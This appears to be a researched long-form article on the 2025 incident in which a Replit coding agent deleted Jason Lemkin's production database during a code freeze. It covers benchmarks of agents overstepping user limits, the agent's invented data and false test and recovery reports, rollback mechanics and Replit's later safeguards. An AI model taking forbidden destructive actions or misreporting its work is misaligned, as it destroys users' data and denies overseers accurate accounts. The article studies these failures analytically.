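*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, searched more aggressively for failures. It drew on 1,000 scenarios and directed each agent's runs towards the kinds that had already caused that agent to overstep. It also added pressure, such as a note about a demo in five minutes or a message apparently forwarded from the chief technology officer. Agents overstepped in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs, which covered four products and five models. Rates ranged from 4.80% for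 Google's Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.20% for the open-source agent OpenHands with GLM-5.

| Agent product | OVEREAGER-GEN: range over three shared models | SNARE: range over five models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11.8–27.7% | 5.4–23.2% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4–13.5% | 6.4–25.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.0–13.1% | 4.8–18.4% |
| OpenHands | 0.2–4.5% | 22.6–57.2% |

OpenHands comes out safest in one study and worst in the other, so the scoring clearly matters. OVEREAGER-GEN counted specific forbidden actions. SNARE also counted any run that left the folder with an extra or missing file, even if the user would have welcomed the change. Its rates were much lower without that rule. In the 16 agent-model pairs whose progress Qu and colleagues plotted, the averages for forbidden actions alone stayed between 1.6% and 6.5%. They say the headline figure measures how often their method can provoke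 overstepping, not how often it happens in normal use. The OVEREAGER-GEN scores are also biased upward, but less so. When two people reviewed 50 of those runs, they agreed with 19 of the 25 violations that the rules had flagged.

Most of these scenarios test whether an agent can infer a limit, but Lemkin had stated his. The evidence on stated limits is mixed. Qu and colleagues tested three models in Claude Code on 76 scenarios, each run with and without a paragraph setting out what the user had consented to. The models overstepped in 17.1%, 21.1% and 15.8% of runs without the paragraph, and in 0.0%, 3.9% and 3.9% with it. This suggests that a written boundary helps a great deal.

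In the full set of 500 scenarios, the benefit of stating a boundary nearly disappeared. One model overstepped in 14.4% of runs when the request contained no boundary and 11.8% when it explicitly put something out of scope, while another model's rates were 13.2% and 10.1%. Neither difference is statistically significant. The full set also varied several other features, and the researchers regard the paired result as an upper bound because it came from scenarios especially sensitive to wording. An explicit limit failed in one run when an agent cleaning up a project deleted a folder called "legacy", including a file marked "do not delete" and another needed for compliance. The agent justified this as clearing away temporary leftovers.

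SNARE can't show how much a prohibition protects. Explicit denial is one of the five ways its scenarios convey the user's wishes, but the study doesn't give a separate rate for those scenarios. Its score also flags agents in scenarios with explicit permission, which made up six of the 26 scenarios that caught at least 80% of the agent-model pairs tested, while seven contained an explicit denial. Both benchmarks also forbid particular actions during permitted work, which is a narrower demand than a freeze on all changes.

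Unfinished-Bench comes closer to Lemkin's situation because it varies where the agent finds the rule and keeps the rest of the task the same. In 97 scenarios with 12 openly available models, agents broke the rule in 32.2% of runs when it was in an internal document and in 4.7% when the user stated it in the request. Pressure to finish raised these rates to 43.6% and 8.5%. The advantage of stating the rule in the request was largest for destructive actions.

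These rates come from tasks that the agent had to either leave unfinished or break the rule to complete, so they would be too high for a freeze during routine conversation. But they could be too low for Lemkin's agent, an older product that had already ignored several of his instructions. Even 4.7% is about one run in 21, and Lemkin worked with his agent for more than a week, which gave it many chances to fail.

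## What the agent said happened, and how far it can be believed

Lemkin could not read the code, so he depended on the agent to tell him what it had done. The agent made false reports both before and after the deletion. The dates do not support the many retellings that merge these reports into one story, in which the agent destroyed the database and then faked records to hide the loss.

### Invented data and test results before the deletion

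Developers often fill an unfinished app with sample data to check that its pages display properly. This is harmless if everyone knows which records are samples. Lemkin did not want such data, and Hackaday reports that he struggled to stop the agent from producing it.

Invented data can also hide a fault. Suppose a page that should list executives is empty because the code queries a column that no longer exists. An agent can correct the query, or it can add code that displays made-up executives whenever the query fails. Both versions look right to someone who tests the app by clicking around in it, but a developer could see the difference in the code.

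Lemkin accused the agent of something like this in his post about 17 July. He wrote that it "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports", and that it lied about a unit test. heise online describes one of the reports, a summary of the system's performance in which the agent wrongly stated that almost everything was working.

The published accounts do not explain what was false about the unit test. The agent may have reported a result without running the test, or run it and misreported the outcome. It may also have written a test so weak that it passed while the app was broken, for example by checking only the invented data. In that case the agent's report would have been accurate, but it would not have shown that the app worked. Lemkin would have seen a message that the test had passed in all of these cases, so he could not easily have told them apart.

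In this post, Lemkin wrote that the agent was covering up bugs. He was describing the working day before he found the database empty, and The Register and heise online both report the events in that order. Other accounts instead say the agent was covering up the deletion.

### When the agent created the 4,000 fictional people

SFist writes that the agent tried to cover up the incident by fabricating reports and user data. *Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025), a paper on the risks of AI in software engineering, lists the deletion, then the 4,000 fictional users, then false test results that the agent generated "to hide its actions". The Register instead treats the fictional people as a separate error, which Lemkin described in a video on LinkedIn.

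That video was probably recorded before the deletion. Viral World News UK's *Artificial Intelligence coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) quotes Lemkin as saying in the video that he had been vibe coding for 80 hours, and that the agent had lied to him "all weekend" and finally admitted lying on purpose. This source is weak and seems to repackage other coverage. SaaStr's summary of an episode of 20VC, an investment podcast, quotes him in nearly the same words, so the video is most likely a clip from that episode.

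The podcast's page, 20VC's *Windsurf x Google x Cognition* (2025), dates the episode to 17 July. 20VC (2025) posted it on YouTube at 13:59 UTC, 6:59 a.m. in California. Lemkin worked with the agent for the rest of that day, and the agent deleted the database that night. The weekend he complained about would then be 12 and 13 July, which fits Rebholz's account of the agent inventing people by 13 July.

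SaaStr's summary complicates this dating because it also mentions that the AI deleted Lemkin's entire database. The summary is undated, so SaaStr may have written it after the deletion. Or Lemkin may have told the podcast about an earlier loss, since he had complained on 13 July that the agent was overwriting the database. Even then, the agent could not have invented the people to hide a deletion that had not yet happened.

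The agent's own messages are also evidence against the cover-up story. In its first message after the deletion, the agent described the database as empty. It would have had no reason to write that if it had just filled the tables with 4,000 fictional people to disguise the loss.

In the video, Lemkin also mentions the eleven warnings in capitals, which Viral World News UK connects with unrequested changes to the code. If he recorded the video before the deletion, the warnings cannot refer to the violation that destroyed the database.

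### The first message about the empty database

The agent reported the loss but did not at first name a cause, writing only that "something happened" after Lemkin's last login "that cleared the data". Lemkin evidently did not yet know who was responsible. In a post that The Register reproduces, he wrote that there would be hell to pay "if" Replit had deleted his database since his last session.

He later treated this vagueness as concealment. According to SaaStr, he said on another episode of 20VC that an agent will lie about why it changed a database, hide the change, and "use passive voice like it did with me".

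Whether the agent concealed anything depends on what the model could read when it wrote the message. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a passage from *Replit CEO*, the article that Briefly summarized, which reports that Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code and then returned to the project to find the records gone. If he had opened a new session, the harness might have given the model little of the earlier work, and the model would have had to guess why the tables were empty. If the model could still read the destructive command and its output, the message left out the obvious cause.

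Any concealment was brief. In the next words Hackaday quotes, the agent acknowledges that Lemkin had not permitted changes to the database and that it had broken his rules. Hackaday does not make clear whether Lemkin had to question it first.

### What the agent confessed to

Lemkin's best-known question, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, already contained the accusation: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed and listed its offences. In other messages it wrote that it had made a "catastrophic error in judgment" and had "panicked". Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again* quotes it as adding that Lemkin had told it to always ask permission and that "I ignored all of it."

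The confession mixes claims about the system with claims about the agent's state of mind. Only the claims about the system can be checked against files, logs and the database.

| The agent's statement | What could check it | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted the production database | Replit's logs | Masad confirmed the deletion |
| It ran "npm run db:push" | A log of its commands | No log is public |
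| It broke a rule in replit.md, a project file | The file as it stood that night | Only the agent's quotation of the rule is public |
| It deleted 1,206 executives and 1,196+ companies | A count of the restored records | No independent count appears to exist |
| It destroyed months of work | The project's history | The app was eight days old |
| It destroyed all versions of the database | An attempt to restore one | The rollback worked |
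| It panicked | No file or log would record this | Only the agent's statement |
| The severity was 95 out of 100 | Nothing, without a defined scale | Only the agent's statement |

The accurate parts of the confession give little reason to believe the rest. Lemkin's question already mentioned the deletion, the missing permission and the freeze, so the agent could have repeated them without knowing why it had acted. Its severity score is also hard to interpret, because Lemkin apparently did not say what the points on the scale meant, and the agent was wrong about whether anyone could recover the data.

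### Why a stated motive is weak evidence

A language model writes a reply by repeatedly predicting what comes next in the text it has been given. When Lemkin asked why the agent had acted, that text described an angry customer, a broken rule and a missing database. Human writing contains many apologies for similar disasters, and "I panicked" is a common excuse for acting hastily against orders. A model can therefore produce a convincing confession without any record of what led it to choose the command.

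Some of the agent's explanation may still be right. If it queried the database, got nothing back and then ran a schema push as an attempted repair, a log would show those events in that order. But the same log would also fit a routine repair, a misread error message or a mistaken belief that the command was safe. The agent said it "panicked", but no evidence from the system favors that explanation over the others.

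A model's explanation of its answer can differ from the process that produced it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the correct answer, 95, it instead described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

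In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

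Neither experiment tested a coding agent explaining a destructive command, so their percentages don't apply to Lemkin's agent. Chen and colleagues also examined reasoning written before an answer, whereas Lemkin's agent confessed after the deletion and after being accused. The confession is, if anything, weaker evidence, because the accusation could have shaped it.

In *Do not yell at the language model*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke says he thinks Lemkin's questioning shaped what the agent said. He infers from Lemkin's posts that Lemkin routinely pressed the agent about its mistakes until it admitted that it had made everything up. Goedecke argues that a model's earlier messages influence its later ones, so an assistant that has presented itself as incompetent becomes more likely to make further mistakes. He recommends correcting errors in a neutral tone, starting a new conversation,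 or returning to the point before the mistake and rewriting the request.

Goedecke offers no measurements, so his claim that reproach leads to more errors needs testing. His point about earlier messages is easier to accept, because the model takes them as input when it writes the next one. Lemkin's agent had already called itself "lazy and deceptive" on 16 July. If that exchange was still in its input on the night of the deletion, the agent had an example of the kind of confession Lemkin would accept.

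Lemkin's own view of how the model behaves also gives a reason to doubt the confession. He called Claude "a heat-seeking missile to make you happy" and said it starts making things up by the third request. When it told him that nobody should ever trust an agent with production data, he noted that it might have said yes just to please him. The same doubt applies to its admission that it had lied on purpose, especially if he had asked several times.

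### The claim that nobody could restore the data

The agent's most consequential false report was that the database could not be recovered. It told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. According to heise online, it also denied that automatic backups existed.

Replit's public documentation contradicted the agent's claim about rollback. The Stack quotes a quick-start guide stating that a rollback also reverses "any database changes", and blames Lemkin for accepting the agent's answer without reading the manual. That is a little harsh, since Replit marketed the product to people who would build software by talking to an agent. The guide also described a rollback as affecting the "development environment", and someone who had just lost a production database might not have realised that the term covered it.

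Masad said the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation, which plausibly explains its mistakes about rollback and backups. In many software projects, returning the code to an earlier version leaves the database unchanged, and the owner needs a separate backup to recover a dropped table. A model with this general information but none about how Replit worked could easily have concluded that a rollback would fail.

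Missing documentation explains less well the agent's claim that it had destroyed every version of the database. With a manual, the agent might have known where Replit kept backups, but it was reporting something that never happened. The company's other explanation, "hallucination", fits the claim better, but the word describes the failure without giving its cause. Neither explains why the agent had misreported test results earlier in the week.

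### Whether the agent lied

Lemkin's use of "lie" changed. On the podcast of 17 July, he said that the agent had admitted lying on purpose. On the later episode, he said that Claude lies but then corrected himself: "more accurately, it speaks truthfully about facts … it has made up." That is closer to describing error than deception. He told Fortune (*AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure*, 2025) that lying was "as much a feature as a bug" of all AI systems.

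Navneet and Chandra argue that human-like phrases such as the agent's "I panicked" can lead developers to credit a system with understanding or emotions and to give it too much control, so they want coding tools to use fewer of them. But they also write that the agent "lied about test results to hide its actions". This attributes a motive to the agent, and the evidence for that motive is no better than the evidence that it panicked.

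The agent's confession had a mixed effect on Lemkin's trust. He wrote that he would never trust Replit again, but in The Stack's view he had believed the agent's claim that it could not undo the damage. People often take an admission of serious fault as a sign of honesty, so the dramatic apology may have made that claim more convincing.

Logs could narrow the dispute by showing whether the agent had information that contradicted its statements, but they wouldn't settle whether a language model can intend to deceive. If the agent reported that a unit test had passed, for example, logs could show whether it misreported a failure or invented a result without running the test. For the claim about recovery, they would need to show whether the agent looked for checkpoints before ruling them out, and what it found.

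If the agent wrote a reasoning trace, the text that some models produce before they answer, a plan in it to keep Lemkin from learning about the deletion would be strong evidence of deception. A trace without such a plan would be weaker evidence of an honest mistake, because the models that Chen and colleagues tested often left out what had influenced them. Replit could also replay the saved conversation up to Lemkin's question and reword the question. If the model said it had panicked in reply to an accusing question, but blamed a software fault in reply to a neutral one, the stated motive would probably have come from the question.

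No such log, trace or replay appears to be public. Navneet and Chandra propose recording an agent's reasoning in logs that nobody can alter, perhaps kept by a third party, because the agent's output may not reflect what it did. An ordinary database log would help check the deletion, since the database server writes it independently of the agent's messages.

On the available evidence, ignorance and guesswork are enough to explain the agent's false claim about recovery. The case for deception is stronger for the test results, because the agent may have had the true results in the text available to it when it reported otherwise. But Lemkin's posts do not show whether it had them.

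### What believing the agent could have cost

Vanlightly points out in *Remediation* that Lemkin recovered his data because he ignored what the agent had told him. Fortune reports that Lemkin was unsure whether the agent had made up its answer or did not know what recovery options existed. The two possibilities are equally dangerous for a user, because either can persuade them to give up on data that Replit could still restore.

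Believing the agent would also have made a later recovery harder. A user who thought the records were gone might start entering them again or rebuild the app around new ones. According to the guide that The Stack quotes, a rollback discards all changes made after the chosen checkpoint. A user who rolled back after a week of rebuilding would therefore lose that week's work unless they had saved it separately.

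Lemkin could check the claim without reading code. He could look for a restore function or, before changing anything else, ask Replit's staff whether a backup existed. It was hard for him to know he needed a second opinion, because he normally took his technical questions to the agent that had just deleted his data.

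## How the data was restored

Lemkin ignored the agent's answer and tried Replit's rollback function, which restored the database. The Register dates his post about it to 19 July, while LatestLY's copy shows 18 July. Time zones may explain the difference, because The Register also dates his post about day 7 a day later than TechTarget's count implies. The rollback probably took place on 18 July in California.

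Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data "manually", which presumably means he started the restore himself. The article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* instead says Replit recovered it. Both can be right, since Lemkin used a function that Replit had built. Masad contacted him that Friday, but no account describes Replit's staff carrying out the restore.

No one has published a count of the restored records, so the evidence that data was restored is stronger than the evidence that all of it was. Lemkin did not mention missing records when he complained about the shared database on 19 July, and he probably would have if hundreds of executives' records had still been missing.

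Some summaries still leave out the recovery. One of the "key takeaways" above Analytics India Magazine's article, which the magazine labels as drafted with AI, is that the agent deleted the database "without warning or a rollback option". The agent had claimed that rollback was not possible, but Lemkin disproved this.

### How the rollback of July 2025 worked

Replit had introduced the rollback function that restored Lemkin's data about two months earlier, in mid-May 2025, under the name "time travel" (release notes, *May 16, 2025*). *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), a post for Neon, explains that Replit's earlier rollback used git, which records successive versions of code. The new function also covered the database. The agent's claim that rollback did not cover databases would therefore have been roughly right a few months earlier, and a model trained on older material could have learned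 it from that material.

Replit's agent creates checkpoints as it works, for example when it finishes a feature or before it tries to fix a serious fault. In July 2025, each checkpoint combined a saved version of the code with a point in the database's history. Neon recorded every change to the data and typically kept that history for up to seven days, so Replit could retrieve the database as it stood at any moment in that period.

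Soto describes what happened when a user chose to preview a checkpoint:

1. Neon created a branch, a second version of the database that started from the checkpoint's exact time. Creating one was quick because the branch shared its unchanged data with the original.
2. Neon started a temporary database server for the branch, so that the preview could read and write without affecting the live data.
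3. Replit loaded the matching code and the agent's memory from that time, then ran the app in a temporary environment.

If the user then confirmed the rollback, Replit made the branch the app's current database. A preview could therefore have safely tested the agent's claim that recovery was impossible. None of the published accounts mentions whether Lemkin used one.

The schema push that the agent said it ran would have changed only the latest state of the database. Older states remained in Neon's history, and to erase them the agent would presumably have needed control of the Neon service as well as the app's connection string. Neon kept this history for only a limited time, so if Lemkin had believed the agent and spent more than a week rebuilding his records, the last good version could have expired.

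According to the quick-start guide that The Stack quotes, a rollback also returned the "AI conversation context" to its earlier state. If a user typed a code-freeze instruction after the chosen checkpoint, the rollback would remove it from the agent's conversation, and the user would have to type it again.

The same reset could remove the conversation about the deletion. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* lists the prompts, the commands and the state of the rollback among the evidence an insurer would want in such a case. A user should therefore save these records before rolling back.

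### The storage system of December 2025

Replit hosted development databases on Neon until 4 December 2025, when it began putting new ones on its own system, Helium, according to its documentation. On 17 December, Replit published *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*, Brewster and Chávez's technical account of its snapshots. The account can help readers understand checkpoints, but it does not describe the system that restored Lemkin's records.

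The storage beneath the newer system dates from 2023. In a post about its design, Replit explains that it divides each project's virtual disk into chunks of 16 MiB (about 17 megabytes), each with its own identifier. A small file called a manifest lists the chunks that make up the disk.

The system never edits a stored chunk. When data in a chunk changes, the system writes a new chunk with a new identifier and a new manifest that lists it, a technique called copy-on-write. The old chunk stays in storage as long as a manifest still lists it.

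Suppose a database occupies 160 MiB, or ten chunks labelled A to J, and all the executives' records are in chunk D. The agent creates a checkpoint and then deletes the records. The system writes a new chunk, D2, without them.

| Moment | Chunks in the current manifest | Chunks in storage |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | A B C **D** E F G H I J | 10 (160 MiB) |
| After the deletion | A B C **D2** E F G H I J | 11 (176 MiB) |
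| After the restore | A B C **D** E F G H I J | 11 (176 MiB) until a clean-up removes D2 |

To restore the database, the system makes the checkpoint's manifest current again, without copying the other nine chunks or reinserting the deleted rows one by one. Two complete copies of the database would have taken 320 MiB, but the two manifests together refer to only 176 MiB of chunks. In practice, dropping a table would change more than one chunk, because PostgreSQL also updates its list of tables and its log of changes.

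The large chunks make small changes inefficient. In *Lessons from Replit and Tiger Data on Storage for Agentic Experimentation*, Freedman (2025) notes that changing 4 KB of data can force the system to write a full 16 MB chunk, about 4,000 times as much. He works for a competitor that stores data in much smaller pieces, but the arithmetic is correct. He considers Replit's design well suited to experiments but less suited to busy databases that make small changes all over the disk.

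Replit also had to choose carefully when to save a manifest, because a snapshot taken halfway through a write can be unusable. When its engineers repeatedly cut the network connection in tests, they got corrupted file systems within seconds. They solved this by saving only when the file system had finished a complete set of changes.

A rollback has to restore code and data to the same point in time. If the agent renames a database column and updates the code to match, restoring only the old code leaves it referring to a column name that no longer exists. Each Replit checkpoint therefore also creates a git commit, a saved version of the code.

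Two of Replit's current help pages are inconsistent about whether a rollback includes the development database by default. *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* lists "Database" as an additional option that the user has to select, while the company's data recovery guide describes the code and development database as being restored together. A user therefore needs to read the confirmation window before rolling back.

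### What a rollback cannot give back

A restore replaces the current database with an earlier copy, so it also removes good records added in between. Suppose an app sells concert tickets. The last checkpoint is at 6 p.m., forty people buy tickets after that, and at 9 p.m. the agent deletes the orders. A rollback to 6 p.m. brings back the older orders but not those forty. The forty buyers have already paid and received their tickets by email, but the app may now show their seats as free and sell them again.

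The owner can repair much of this by downloading the payment company's records and entering the missing orders by hand. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on changing an agent's instructions while it works, calls an action compensable when, as here, it can't be reversed exactly but someone can still bring about an acceptable result. For example, someone who sends a mistaken email can send a correction, and a traveller can cancel a booking for a fee. The paper calls an action irreversible when no such remedy exists or when it would cost too much.

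Rolling back an agent's memory can add to the damage. Suppose an agent is paying refunds from a list and marks each one as paid. After a rollback, the list shows some of these refunds as unpaid, and the agent doesn't remember sending them, so it may send them again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, reports this kind of failure in systems that repeat earlier actions after a restart. It recommends linking every outside action to the record that justified it, so that people can later find the payments or messages that need correcting. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey classified provided any way to roll back.

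These problems probably mattered little for Lemkin's unfinished app, but they would have mattered to other Replit customers in July 2025 even if the agent had deleted nothing. Because customers built and ran their apps on the same database, rolling back a new page design could also erase every record users had added since the checkpoint.

Rolling back to a checkpoint on Replit now never changes the production database. An owner who loses live data has to use a separate restore function, which by default can return the database to any second of the past seven days. In the ticket example, restoring to one second before the deletion would recover the forty orders. Replit also offers daily backups, scheduled near midnight, on its paid plans. Restoring the previous night's backup would lose about 21 hours of orders.

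The restore to a chosen second comes with a warning that the owner can afterwards go further back but not forward. Starting too early could permanently discard good records, so an owner who doesn't know exactly when the deletion happened should start with the latest plausible time, check the result, and move earlier if the records are still missing.

### Where the surviving copy has to be

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent lacks the credentials to delete the backup. Kaya and colleagues compare Lemkin's case with two incidents from 2026 in which agents deleted backups along with the production data. They write that in all three cases the data was "saved by a layer the agent could not reach".

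Their experiments show how easily an agent can delete a backup kept beside the original. One task asked agents to tidy a production database by removing everything the application did not use. The request listed five tables to keep, but not a backup of the orders table in the same database. An agent looking for unused tables can mistake such a backup for clutter. Agents deleted it in this task and also when asked to free disk space. Protected records were lost in 392 trials, and in 215 of these the backup was the only loss. The agents ran on small models, and the wording of the tidying request strongly encouraged the deletion, so the proportion is a poor guide to how often Replit's agent would do the same.

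Backups outside the database worked much better. In a separate test without an AI model, the researchers ran a fixed set of mistaken commands on four database systems, including PostgreSQL. They could undo every loss of protected rows using the minimum backup that each supplier recommends, such as a copy of the database file or a full copy with a log of later changes. Default settings matter too. Apache Cassandra, which they also tested, takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, and none of its 432 trials with agents under the supplier's basic set-up ended in permanent loss of protected rows. MySQL permanently lost protected rows in 15% of its trials, although the researchers had cleared a log that might have helped to rebuild the data.

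Backup settings need the same protection as the backups themselves. On Replit, an owner can shorten the production database's recovery history to six hours or switch it off. An agent that could change this setting could make recovery impossible before anyone noticed missing data, even if it could not change or delete the stored copies directly.

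## What Replit changed and what its agent can still affect

The rollback recovered Lemkin's records, but an agent could still empty another customer's database. Two days later, Masad announced changes intended to prevent that. The most important one removed the agent's direct access to live data. The agent can still affect live data indirectly, mostly through changes the user approves and credentials the user adds.

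### Masad's statement of 20 July 2025

In his post on X, which LatestLY reproduces in part, Masad wrote of the deletion, "Unacceptable and should never be possible." He said his team had started rolling out separate databases "to prevent this categorically". Replit was also preparing staging environments, a fix that would force the agent to search Replit's documentation, and a planning and chat mode that would let users talk to the agent without risking their code.

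NDTV quotes Masad's promise to refund Lemkin "for the trouble". The published accounts give no amount and do not confirm that Replit paid, so it is unclear whether any refund covered the more than $600 in extra charges that Lemkin had reported.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Start | First users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | The agent could change live data while building | 21 July 2025, in beta | Owners of new apps |
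| Required documentation search | The agent gave wrong answers about rollback | Rollout under way on 20 July 2025 | Not published |
| One-click restore | Data could disappear through an agent's mistake | Already available at the time of the deletion | Existing users, including Lemkin |
| Planning or chat-only mode | Users could not talk to the agent without risking changes | 5 September 2025 | Users of any app with the agent enabled |
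| Staging environments | Users had no safe place to rehearse a change | No launch date published | Not published |

It is unclear what Replit improved about the restore function. SaaStr says Replit extended checkpoints to cover the database and the conversation with the agent, but the quick-start guide that The Stack quoted in July already described rollback of both. Replit's follow-up post on secure vibe coding presented checkpoints and rollback alongside the new separation of databases, although Lemkin had already used rollback to recover his data.

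Replit added the documentation search in response to the agent's false claim that nobody could restore the database. An agent that consults Replit's guide before answering should find that a rollback is possible, and SaaStr expected it to start suggesting one unprompted. But a search can't guarantee a correct answer, because the agent may misread the guide or add false information. Replit does not seem to have published how often the agent now answers such questions correctly.

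### Safety features from before the deletion

Replit was already advertising safety features before the agent deleted Lemkin's data. In its release notes of 16 May 2025, it announced a scan for common security problems in an app's code, previews of earlier checkpoints and the "time travel" function. It had also announced a login system for apps, a security scan before deployment and a sandbox for the agent. A sandbox limits what a program can access on the computer where it runs, and Replit's was meant to prevent the agent from accidentally erasing key files.

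The company had therefore foreseen that its agent might delete something important by mistake, but the sandbox protected files. Lemkin's agent sent its command to a database server over a connection it was allowed to use, so it could empty the tables without touching a protected file. The security scans did not help either, because they look for weaknesses in an app's code, and the shared database was part of Replit's own design.

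### The slow separation of older apps

Replit gave the first users separate databases on Monday 21 July, the day after Masad's post, according to Tessl, a company that makes tools for AI coding. In its launch announcement, Replit described the feature as a beta for new apps and promised to move existing apps automatically. The quick launch suggests that Replit had started on the feature before the deletion. A reply in *Remix an app uses the same database on new app*, a forum thread about copied apps, mentions "a bigger rework for databases in progress", but the reply is undated, so it doesn't confirm that the work began before the deletion.

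The move was less automatic than Replit had promised. Replit told owners of older apps whose development database still ran on Neon to turn on the "Create production database" setting when they published. Owners who overlooked it presumably kept running their live app on the database the agent was changing.

Copied apps took longest to fix. A copy could still use the original app's database, so the agent's work on the copy could change the original's live data. In the forum thread, one user who had just learned of this wrote that they had "almost wrecked a perfectly good app". Replit warned that the problem could affect any app copied before 9 January 2026 from one that had a database. Replit first planned to shut down the shared databases on 30 April 2026, according to an earlier version of its upgrade guide, then postponed the shutdown to 8 June.

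For these apps, the failure that Masad had promised to prevent "categorically" remained possible for almost eleven months after his statement. The shutdown ended that risk, but it also meant that owners who did nothing could permanently lose their data. Some owners had to type commands to export the old database and import it into a new one. Those who could not code would probably have asked the agent to do it.

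### How changes reach live data now

Replit states in its late 2026 documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database. The workspace and the published app still use the variable DATABASE_URL, but it now has a different value in each. In the agent's sessions, it points to the development database. The agent views live data through a read replica, a read-only copy of the production database that Replit keeps up to date.

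A customer's forum post from early 2026, *Agent can't see Neon production data?*, fits this description. The customer wrote that the agent had been able to "look but not touch" live data for months, which made faults easier to find. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the barrier.

The agent's changes to the structure of the development database reach production only when the user publishes the app:

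1. Replit compares the two databases and uses drizzle-kit to write a migration that would give production the same structure. Thom calls this approach deterministic, meaning that the same two structures always produce the same migration. No language model decides what to change.
2. Replit flags any change that could remove data.
3. The user can open a preview, in which the new version of the app runs on a temporary copy of production that already has the migration.
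4. If the user approves, Replit applies the migration to the live database, sometimes stopping the app briefly.

The preview provides much of what Masad promised staging environments would. It also suits people who, like Lemkin, check an app by clicking around in it, because they can see whether the pages still work before any customer is affected.

Experienced users took time to accept the process. In *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a customer who had worked with databases since 1989 wanted to turn a free-text field into one with a fixed set of allowed values. Live records already used the field, so their contents had to be converted at the same time as the code changed, and the customer could find no way to do this on Replit. A contributor to *Change Management on Deployed Apps* worried instead that Replit was giving beginners the tools without explaining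 why or how to use them.

### What the agent can still affect

The approval step protects live data only if the user understands what they are approving. In the earlier hypothetical app with 1,206 executives, the agent accidentally leaves their table out of the schema file. A schema push now destroys only test rows. If the agent recreates the table before the user publishes, the two databases match again and production loses nothing. If nobody notices the mistake, Replit finds a table in production that development lacks and proposes a migration that would drop the live table.

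Replit should flag that change, because the table contains data. But the warning may appear among several changes that the user did ask for, and the user may never have seen the table's name. The user would naturally ask the agent for advice, which made the mistake and may explain the deletion as a routine clean-up.

Users can lose data even more easily when a column is renamed. Suppose the agent renames the column "company" to "employer" in development. Production still has "company", so comparing the two structures can't show whether the agent renamed the column or deleted it and created a new one. Replit asks the user which it was, and according to its documentation, the data is lost unless the user confirms the rename. A nervous user who refuses anything unfamiliar could therefore lose every executive's employer.

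Publishing can also replace live data. Replit offers to fill the production database with the current development data, which is useful when an app first goes live, but warns that this overwrites any data already in production. If the agent has filled the development database with invented people, as Lemkin's agent did, their records would replace those of real people.

The agent can also affect production data through the app's code, which it writes, because a published app has to be able to write to its production database. If the agent added a routine that cleared a table and loaded sample companies each time the app started, it would do no harm in development. After publication, the routine would run with the production connection string and delete real companies. The migration check would probably not flag it, because the changes that Replit's documentation says need care all concern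 the database's structure. A preview could expose the problem, but only if the user opened a page where the missing companies should appear.

#### Credentials that the user adds

Some customers keep their data with another provider, such as Supabase, and store the credential in Replit's Secrets tool. The barrier Replit describes covers the production database it manages. Replit's documentation mentions no such barrier for outside databases, and it says the agent can check users' Secrets. If the stored credential allows changes and the live app uses the same database, the user has largely recreated the arrangement of July 2025 and would have to rely on the other provider's backups. Users could avoid this arrangement by keeping a separate outside database for development, or by giving the workspace a read-only login if the agent only needs to look at the data.

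A user can also give the agent the connection string, including the password, for Replit's own production database. Owners can display this string, and Replit warns them not to paste it into a chat. With it, an agent could presumably connect with the same rights as the published app.

Even without a credential, the agent can affect the production database by writing commands that the user runs. The customer who described the agent as able to "look but not touch" reported that it could no longer see production from around 24 February 2026. After that, the customer asked the agent to write queries and ran them by hand. Those queries were for finding faults, but someone who cannot read SQL, the language of database commands, would have trouble telling a command that searches data from one that deletes it. Replit opens production data in read-only mode, and the owner has to turn on editing before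 changing it. It is unclear from the documentation whether this setting also restricts commands typed into the SQL console.

Each of these routes requires the user to do something, such as publish, approve or paste, whereas in July 2025 the agent needed no user action. An agent working unattended on a new Replit app, without outside credentials, should no longer be able to empty the live database.

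### Whether a user can now enforce a freeze

Lemkin welcomed the changes but did not think they solved his problem. He told Fortune that they were "good, important steps on a journey" and that apps built this way were not yet ready for many commercial uses. SaaStr gave Replit "kudos (mostly)" and thought the planned chat mode would have let the team keep asking questions during the freeze. But it added that the mode "wouldn't seem to truly enforce code freezes".

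SaaStr wrote this before Replit introduced plan mode, which appeared in the release notes *September 5, 2025*, almost seven weeks after Masad's statement. According to *Replit puts AI coding agents on a leash with plan mode* (Sawers, 2025), Anthropic had added a similar mode to Claude Code in June, before Lemkin's agent deleted the data.

Sawers reports that Plan mode prevents the agent from changing code but still lets it inspect the project, search documentation and answer questions. Users had wanted this. One user he quotes had often asked the agent how something could be done, only to see it "fly off to develop it without discussion". Another had started asking for a plan in a text file, because the agent then usually left everything else alone.

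Plan Mode covers much of what Lemkin needed on the night of the deletion. In *Plan Mode is 3 months old*, a forum member recommends using it to find faults by having the agent analyse an error, then questioning its plan several times before letting it build. Replit charges for every answer, including those given during planning, and one user in Sawers's article paid four cents to ask what their app did.

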